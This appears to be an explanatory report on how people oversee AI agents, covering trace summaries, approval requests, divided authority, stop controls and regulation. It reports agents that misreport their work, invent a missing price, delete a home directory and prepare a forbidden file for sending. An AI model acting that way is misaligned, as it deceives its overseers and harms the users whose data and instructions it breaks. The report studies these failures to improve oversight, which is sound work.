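OpenAI used models to help read billions of runs, and even one run can be too long for a person to read in full. Many agents therefore add a summary to the trace they show their overseer. A trace or approval request can help her catch more errors by letting her perceive, understand or anticipate something she would otherwise miss, but it can also make her feel better informed without helping her catch more. Researchers need to measure error detection and confidence separately to tell which has happened.

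### A long trace and a false report

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and the live browser.

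One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. According to the trace, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the browser cart held only two.

The pizza task still went best, with one wrong result in nine completed attempts. The recipe result was wrong in five of ten and the aquarium result in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer either.

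Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many wanted to leave the agent running and check its work later, but one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". A long trace supports perception only if the overseer reads all of it, and even then some of it may be false.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could always open the full trace.

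| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. The percentages for wrong answers come from only 23 judgements per summary. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

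When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." The aquarium task shows why a reasonable process is poor evidence that the answer is right. A careful person would also look up the pass and daily prices, multiply the daily prices by four visits, and subtract. The agent can follow the same steps and still give a wrong answer because it made up one of the prices.

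Screenshots can mislead in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of", but such evidence doesn't help her check a criterion she hasn't thought of.

But participants also used the process to find errors, for example by noticing that the agent had skipped a step. Some felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other summaries. On average, participants liked the full trace least but expected it to help them most to check an answer.

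### Faster, but more confident when wrong

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

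The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

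Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a small correction for small samples. Participants who recognised a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface, and the typical spread of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. They report it as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

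The effect on accuracy was only 0.18, and all of it came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They caught the same number of errors as before, but their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose by 0.85, a large effect.

Participants using the original trace were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. That is a problem because overseers rely on doubt to decide when to look again.

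The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the specifications by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded that the agent had met it, even if the trace was wrong. The shopping cart with the missing item would have received a tick under that rule. One participant complained that the system always seemed "100% confident".

With only 12 participants, all these effects are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, includes a large improvement. The interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero. The time and confidence comparisons also use only part of the data, so the two averages in each may come from different people and tasks. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced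 differences in accuracy.

### What the agent assumed, missed or never searched

The aquarium in the first study charges Washington State residents a different price, and its site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent assumed the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed. A list of the agent's steps is unlikely to reveal this assumption, because leaving a box unticked isn't a step. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state.

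A summary also needs to show which requirements the agent failed to meet, and whether it found contrary evidence or no evidence. A line such as "Youth price: not found, estimated" would have shown participants where to look. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

It's harder to show what the agent never searched. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll through a section whose heading was visible on the screen. The recipes it lists may all be correct even though the list is incomplete, and links to the sources only take the overseer to pages the agent has already read. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. A summary could list skipped sites and sections, but only those the agent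 had identified.

People also change their criteria as they see results. In the first study, some participants added dishes after seeing the menu or asked for a different format after seeing the output. One decided that five of the six tuna recipes were "probably good enough". Three noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, and they differed on whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price.

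An overseer's requirements can change while the agent works, so a list written at the start may be out of date by the time she reads it. A tick on the list may then mean that the agent has met a requirement she no longer has. Participants asked to be able to edit the requirements and assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain necessary even as models improve, partly because users' criteria are personal and keep changing.

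### Knowing enough for the moment

Showing every assumption, source and skipped page would again give the overseer a long trace to read. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that an operator should know everything at all times. They interviewed 16 people who work with robots in settings such as search and rescue, fruit picking, mine inspection and manufacturing.

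Their framework compares the awareness a task requires at a given moment with the awareness the operator has. Her knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. She may realise too late, or never, that a robot needs help. She may also know more than the task requires, which does no immediate harm but can tire her or leave her unable to do other work.

Some interviewees described serious mistakes. Operators in a rescue exercise took over from a robot that was moving slowly up a rocky slope, because their screen didn't show the terrain clearly enough. The robot rolled over and broke the drone on its back. In other cases, an operator watched one robot for too long while another got into trouble.

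According to the interviewees, operators need more awareness when the surroundings are unfamiliar, when someone could get hurt, when time is short, or when they supervise more robots. People supervising several robots wanted a broad picture of the mission instead of details about each robot. Some who couldn't keep up slowed the robots down. Interviewees also suggested letting operators ask a robot what it is doing and having it warn them before it needs help.

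For software agents, this suggests brief reports on routine work that is easy to undo and more detail before a risky step. Some interviewees needed less awareness late in a mission because they had learned what to expect. That finding may not carry over to software agents, because an agent may become less predictable late in a session if compaction has removed one of its instructions.

All 16 interviewees agreed that the required awareness changes over time, but the interviewers had assumed this by asking how it fluctuates. Fourteen of them worked in robotics research or engineering, and they were describing their own past mistakes. It can also be hard to know in advance what an operator will need. Until 10:10, the developer had no reason to care who else could move files into "old-data".

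### Displays that show consequences

An approval request also has to help the overseer project what the action will lead to, because the action hasn't happened yet. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of request with 80 unpaid volunteers. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

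Each participant used one display and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 s | 44 |
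| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 s | 43 |

The last display showed in one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this was allowed.

Unlike in the third Magentic-UI study, people here caught more errors, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with each richer display. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the organised display. One sentence may be too short to explain how such steps connect.

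The best display's drawbacks look larger when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that these approval rates still hold. Compared with the short description, the best display would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of safe requests and add nearly five hours of reading. It could be a good choice for bank transfers and a terrible one for temporary files. Approval fatigue would probably change these rates, too.

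An overseer may read a file command correctly and still misunderstand what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because the command line reads that symbol as the home directory. Among the reports that showed whether users could recover from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so this figure may be too high for ordinary mistakes.

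Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed a list of the affected files. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still held for the user's review. The overseer no longer has to predict what a command will do, because she can see its effects on files before they become permanent. But she still has to recognise any bad change in the list, and her review comes too late if the agent has already read a password.

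### Plan previews

A plan preview shows what an agent intends to do before it starts, which should help with projection. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested previews with 248 people and an agent that handled simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight. Depending on the condition, participants could edit the plan, check each action, do both or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

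The researchers expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, as debugging does with code. But people could still misjudge the agent when its plan looked plausible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the result by saying that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes in their plans, but their plans are probably also more convincing.

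A preview also can't include what the agent hasn't yet discovered. Even a perfect aquarium plan would have lacked the youth price. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Checkpoints during a task may help overseers find errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end. It also cites a less encouraging experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or having a model review it. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

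### Deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues propose making overseers think before they approve. An overseer might record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see it. At important moments, the interface might display a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The agent might have to wait for explicit verification before a consequential step. It might also offer her several options instead of one to accept or reject.

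Suppose the developer has to write down what she expects "old-data" to contain before she sees the list of files. If she writes "old test exports" and the list includes orders, she will probably stop and investigate. But friction like this can't help her learn the machine name if the request leaves it out.

Friction also takes time. If the question takes 15 seconds to answer, 80 requests in an afternoon take an extra 20 minutes, and by the tenth request she may be typing the same words each time. Mitchell and colleagues propose these remedies but don't test them on people who oversee agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

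They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether overseers still catch them. This would measure detection directly, and showing people their results might also teach them something, as it seemed to do for the 36 programmers. But assessing one person takes many planted errors. If she catches seven out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. Employers could also use the results against her, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues recognise.

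### A request to delete files

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. The developer's original approval box has all three problems:

> The agent wants to run: rm -rf old-data
>
> Approve / Reject

A better request for the same deletion might look like this:

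| Part of the request | Text | Level of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Your instruction, 9:00 | "Free 50 GB. Delete nothing on srv-14 until I say so." | Comprehension |
| Action | Delete "old-data" on srv-14, the production server (1,840 files, 22 GB) | Perception |
| Changed since the agent last looked | A colleague added 212 files of last year's orders at 10:10 | Perception |
| Effect | Frees 22 GB; a job that reads this directory at 2:00 a.m. will fail | Projection |
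| Undo | No backup on srv-14, so the loss may be permanent | Projection |
| Not checked | Backups elsewhere; whether anyone needs the files | Comprehension |
| Choices | Keep this directory / Delete nothing on srv-14 / Copy to the archive, then delete / Delete now | – |

The instruction should come from the saved conversation, because compaction may have removed it from the agent's context. The program that runs the commands should supply the action and the file counts, since the agent's account may be as wrong as the report about the shopping cart. Each line should link to its evidence so the developer can check it without reading everything.

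The choices follow two suggestions from Salerno and colleagues. She can reject only this deletion or rule out all deletions on srv-14. There is no "always allow" button, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. Holding the deletion for later review would leave the files taking up space she needs, so the request includes an option to copy them to an archive before deleting them.

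The request includes no warning that the deletion would break her instruction. Hossain and colleagues left out such verdicts to keep their comparison fair, but a real product could reasonably add a warning. She might then treat any request without one as safe. Nobody has tested this particular request. A good test would include some versions with false or missing lines to see whether people notice.

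Eighty full requests of this kind would take about 44 minutes at the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, compared with 22 minutes for short descriptions. The developer should therefore get full requests only for deletions that are hard to undo, and review the temporary files together in one batch. She would then also have reason to treat a full request as a warning.

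## Dividing authority between local and remote overseers

Even a good approval request can go to the wrong person. An on-site overseer and a remote one often each have only some of the facts needed to judge an agent's action, so an organisation has to decide which of them has the final say.

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor's agent maintains a hospital's medication-ordering system. It is about to install a new drug list that records doses of liquid medicines in milligrams of the drug instead of millilitres of liquid, which should reduce mix-ups between weak and strong versions of the same medicine. The installation takes six minutes, during which the agent converts 600 open orders. A ward pharmacist is on site, and an engineer works at the vendor's office 300 miles away.

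The pharmacist knows that one ward switched to a substitute painkiller this morning because of a shortage. The substitute contains 4 milligrams per millilitre instead of the usual 2, so she halved the volumes in that ward's orders from 5 millilitres to 2.5. Nobody entered the new strength in the system, so the agent would convert 2.5 millilitres into 5 milligrams, half of what the doctor intended.

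The engineer knows that the hospital's dispensing cabinets will keep reading doses as millilitres until someone restarts them. On the other wards, an order for 5 millilitres would correctly become 10 milligrams, but a cabinet would read the "10" as 10 millilitres and give a double dose.

In the deferral games of Garber and colleagues, one player can safely decide alone if the other has no information to add. Local and remote overseers each have information the other lacks, so either might approve a dangerous change if they decide alone.

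### Four ways to divide the decision

If the pharmacist decides, the engineer's knowledge has to reach her in a form she can use. She could act on "Cabinets will give double doses until someone restarts them" but not on a note about a legacy data field. She could misjudge the technology without noticing, because the double doses would occur on other wards and the engineer would see only that she had approved the change. She might also take ten minutes to answer between other tasks. If she stops a sound change, the hospital keeps the old list and its mix-ups for longer.

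If the engineer decides, the missing fact is less likely to reach him, because the pharmacist doesn't know that anyone needs it and he might not think to ask whether any ward had changed its stock. His screen would show 600 orders converted without an error, so the half doses would be a silent defect. He may answer faster than she would if approvals are his main job, but more slowly if he serves forty hospitals. A false stop barely affects him, since the hospital bears the consequences, so he may stop changes too readily. If his employer counts finished updates, he may instead stop them too rarely.

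Under a third arrangement, both people must approve the change. This needs the least explanation, because the pharmacist can stop the change over the bottles without knowing anything about cabinets, and the engineer can stop it without knowing about the bottles. Each approval should record what the person checked and when. Approvals should also expire, because the ward's stock may change between one person's approval at 2:00 and the other's at 2:40. A mistake goes unnoticed only if both people make it, which is most likely when both rely on the same faulty summary.

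The change also has to wait for the slower person to respond. If each can be reached 90% of the time, independently of the other, both can be reached only 81% of the time. That is acceptable for a new drug list, but could be disastrous for a correction to a dose limit that is already harming patients.

The hospital could also leave routine changes to the pharmacist and send specified ones to the engineer, such as any change that alters dose units or affects a device. The engineer then needs case details only for the changes sent to him, and only those changes wait for him. Mistakes by whoever wrote the rule are the most likely to go unnoticed. For example, if the rule treats all drug-list updates as routine, the engineer will never hear about this one. The program that installs changes should apply the rule to what a change does, since the agent's description may be wrong.

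To compare the arrangements roughly, suppose that 80 of 100 proposed changes are sound, ten have a problem with local conditions and ten have a technical problem. Each overseer catches 80% of the problems in their own field and 10% of those in the other's, and wrongly stops 10% of sound changes. Under the rule for specified cases, the engineer receives nine of the changes with technical problems, two of those with local problems and 16 sound ones.

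| Who decides | Faulty changes installed | Sound changes stopped | Changes the engineer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Engineer | 11 | 8 | 100 |
| Both must agree | 3.6 | 15.2 | 100 |
| Pharmacist, with specified cases going to the engineer | 6.1 | 8 | 27 |

If both must agree, the hospital installs a third as many faulty changes as when one person decides, but it stops nearly twice as many sound ones and uses the most staff time. A mixture may be better. If the pharmacist could also stop the changes that go to the engineer, the hospital would install about 4.5 faulty changes and stop about 9.4 sound ones, and he would still review only 27 changes.

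But this depends heavily on the rule. If the rule sent him only three of the ten technical problems, the mixture would install nearly nine faulty changes.

### Layers of oversight and shared responsibility

The pharmacist and the engineer can also hold different powers instead of sharing one decision. The framework by Gaube and colleagues separates real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In its radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, while a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. An overseer who finds a risk she can't reduce herself can pass it to another layer of oversight.

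In the hypothetical hospital, the pharmacist would have authority to stop this installation. The engineer, who sees many installations, could pause the change at every hospital with the same cabinets. A compliance officer could require wards to record substitute medicines before anyone converts their orders. But the engineer and compliance officer act more slowly and would protect only later patients, so someone still has to catch the problem in time for current patients. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which might need limits built in before use.

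Adding overseers can also make each of them less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. Writing down the overseers' roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because the other is also responsible. The exercise didn't measure whether the two people actually checked less, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

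The numbers above give a rough idea of how large a drop in care would cancel the benefit of the second check. Suppose that each overseer relies on the other and catches only 40% of the problems in their own field and 5% of those in the other's. Together they would install 11.4 of the 20 faulty changes, slightly more than either would install working carefully alone. A smaller drop in care would leave the second check with some value, but less than the hospital thinks it has.

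The hospital could reduce this risk by asking the two people different questions. The pharmacist would confirm the strength of the medicines in stock, and the engineer would confirm that the cabinets can read the new units. Neither could then assume that the other had covered their question. They could also answer before seeing each other's decision. A problem may still fall outside both questions, so each person should be able to stop the change for any reason.

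Clear roles also help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift responsibility for failures from designers onto individual overseers, who become scapegoats. If the pharmacist approves the change because nobody told her about the cabinets, her signature doesn't make her responsible for the double doses.

### Where a stop control must act

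An overseer's power to stop a change is of little use if the stop control doesn't reach the process making the change. Suppose the agent has started a conversion script on the hospital's server. A stop message in the agent's chat might keep the model from choosing another step, but the script would keep converting orders. Summer Yue faced a similar problem when her messages failed and she had to end the processes on the computer itself.

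The pharmacist's control should therefore act in the hospital's system, between the agent and the orders. It should end running scripts, cancel scheduled jobs and withdraw access from the agent and any sub-agents. It also has to work when the connection to the vendor is down and the engineer's control can't work.

The system also needs a default action for when the connection is lost. Some robotaxis are designed to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time, but the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that this assumes they can pull over without the assistant's guidance.

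For the drug list, stopping halfway could be worse than finishing or never starting. After three minutes, 300 orders would be in milligrams and 300 in millilitres. A nurse who read "10" might give 5 or 10 millilitres, depending on which unit she assumed. Restoring the backup from before the installation would fix the units but erase any orders doctors had entered since.

Designers can avoid much of this danger by having the agent convert a copy of the orders and then switch to it in a single step. Stopping before the switch then leaves the old orders untouched. After the switch, the control should let the overseer reverse the change and show how long that will take. If a step can't be interrupted safely, the overseer needs to know before it starts so she can refuse it.

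A test of the control should measure the time from pressing the button to the last change in the orders, because the screen may show "stopped" well before the script has ended. This is the time an intervention needs to take effect in the time budget for stepping in. Testers should use a copy of the hospital's system and press the button at several points in the conversion, including while the connection is cut and while a sub-agent is running. They should then check whether a nurse could safely use the orders as they stand. Night staff should take part, since they may have to use the control without help.

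Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a control works reliably, because a control that fails one time in ten would still pass 20 tests in a row about 12% of the time. An update to the agent or the ordering system could also break a control that used to work, so the hospital needs to repeat the tests after each update.

### Handing over to another overseer

Oversight also has to continue through a change of shift. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person who takes over from an AI system needs enough situational awareness to do so safely. A person who takes over from another overseer needs it too, and may have only a note to go on.

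Suppose that the pharmacist stops the change at 2:15 and goes home at 3:00. If her note says "Drug list on hold, waiting for vendor", the evening pharmacist may approve the change as soon as the vendor says it is ready. A better note might read:

> The new drug list is not installed. At 2:45 I checked that no orders had been converted and that nothing was running. I stopped the installation because ward 6 has a substitute painkiller at 4 mg/ml and the list assumes 2 mg/ml. Someone needs to correct the ward 6 orders before you approve it, even if the vendor says it's ready. The engineer is checking whether the cabinets can read the new units and hasn't answered yet. The agent will ask again at 6:00, and you and the engineer must both approve. Either of you can stop it, and your switch is in the pharmacy office.

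A handover note should contain the current state and how the writer checked it, the reason for the last decision, and what would have to change before anyone reversed it. The incoming overseer also needs to know what is still uncertain, what will happen next, who can decide, and how to stop the agent. The reason is particularly important because without it she can't tell whether a new fact should change that decision. An agent could draft the note, but someone should compare it with the system's records, since it can leave out a restriction or include something false.

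The note tells the evening pharmacist about the restriction on ward 6, but it doesn't stop the agent, whose context may no longer include that restriction. The outgoing pharmacist should therefore also block the change in the system. She should keep her authority until her colleague has read the note and accepted it. Otherwise, there may be half an hour when each thinks the other is in charge. Pharmacists should avoid handing over during a conversion, because the note could be out of date before anyone reads it.

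### What EU law requires

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act set duties for the oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". A stop button that left half of the hospital's orders in each unit would probably not meet that standard.

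Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to the legal summary in the report by Langer and colleagues, these people can be employees who use the system or outsiders. The hospital could therefore appoint both the pharmacist and the engineer. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the Act specifies little about technical design. For example, it doesn't set a maximum time for a stop to take effect.

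The Act generally doesn't choose between the four arrangements either. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks are sensible because each person might otherwise rely on the other.

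Amendments in 2026 delayed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The earlier date is for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education and the administration of justice. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

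Many agents may fall outside these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. If the ordering software were a medical device and the agent one of its safety components, the duties would probably apply from August 2028. If the agent were only a maintenance tool, the duties might never apply, although its mistakes could be just as harmful.

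Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Agents widen the information gaps between the company that builds the model, the company that builds the agent and the deployer. For instance, the model's developer might know that the model often confuses units, while the pharmacist who has to approve its work does not.

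### US proposals for remote assistants

U.S. proposals for overseeing remote assistants have focused on robotaxis and driverless trucks. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, and for the delay between them and their vehicles. It would also require companies to report on remote assistance. As of November 2026, he appears not to have introduced it.

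A proposal in the House of Representatives, the BUILD America 250 Act, goes further by requiring remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for driverless commercial vehicles to be in the United States or one of its territories, according to the text quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The requirement is part of a large transport package that is not yet law. In November, Land Line's *Bathroom break for truckers?* (2026) still described the package as the House version of the highway bill.

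Rules on location and network delay would probably do little for assistants' situational awareness. Most of the delay comes from the time people take to answer, and the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was already in the US. Qualifications may matter more, but someone with a US driving licence may know the rules of the road and still be unable to interpret a street scene through a camera.

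Reporting is more promising, because outsiders can't currently tell how often assistants intervene. In January, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the introduction of a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries. These reports would help show how often cars get stuck, but to judge remote oversight, regulators would also need to know how often assistants give wrong answers and what their screens showed at the time.

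The regulator, NHTSA, has started to revise its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. Its July request for public comments covered remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). That month NHTSA also warned developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of the law takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes its rules on where remote drivers work and how they are licensed. If those rules cover only remote drivers, they may not affect most robotaxi companies, which use remote assistants instead. The law also sets requirements for "local incident technicians" who work on site. A technician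 standing beside a stopped car can ask the fire crew where they need it to go, which a remote assistant might not be able to work out from the car's cameras.
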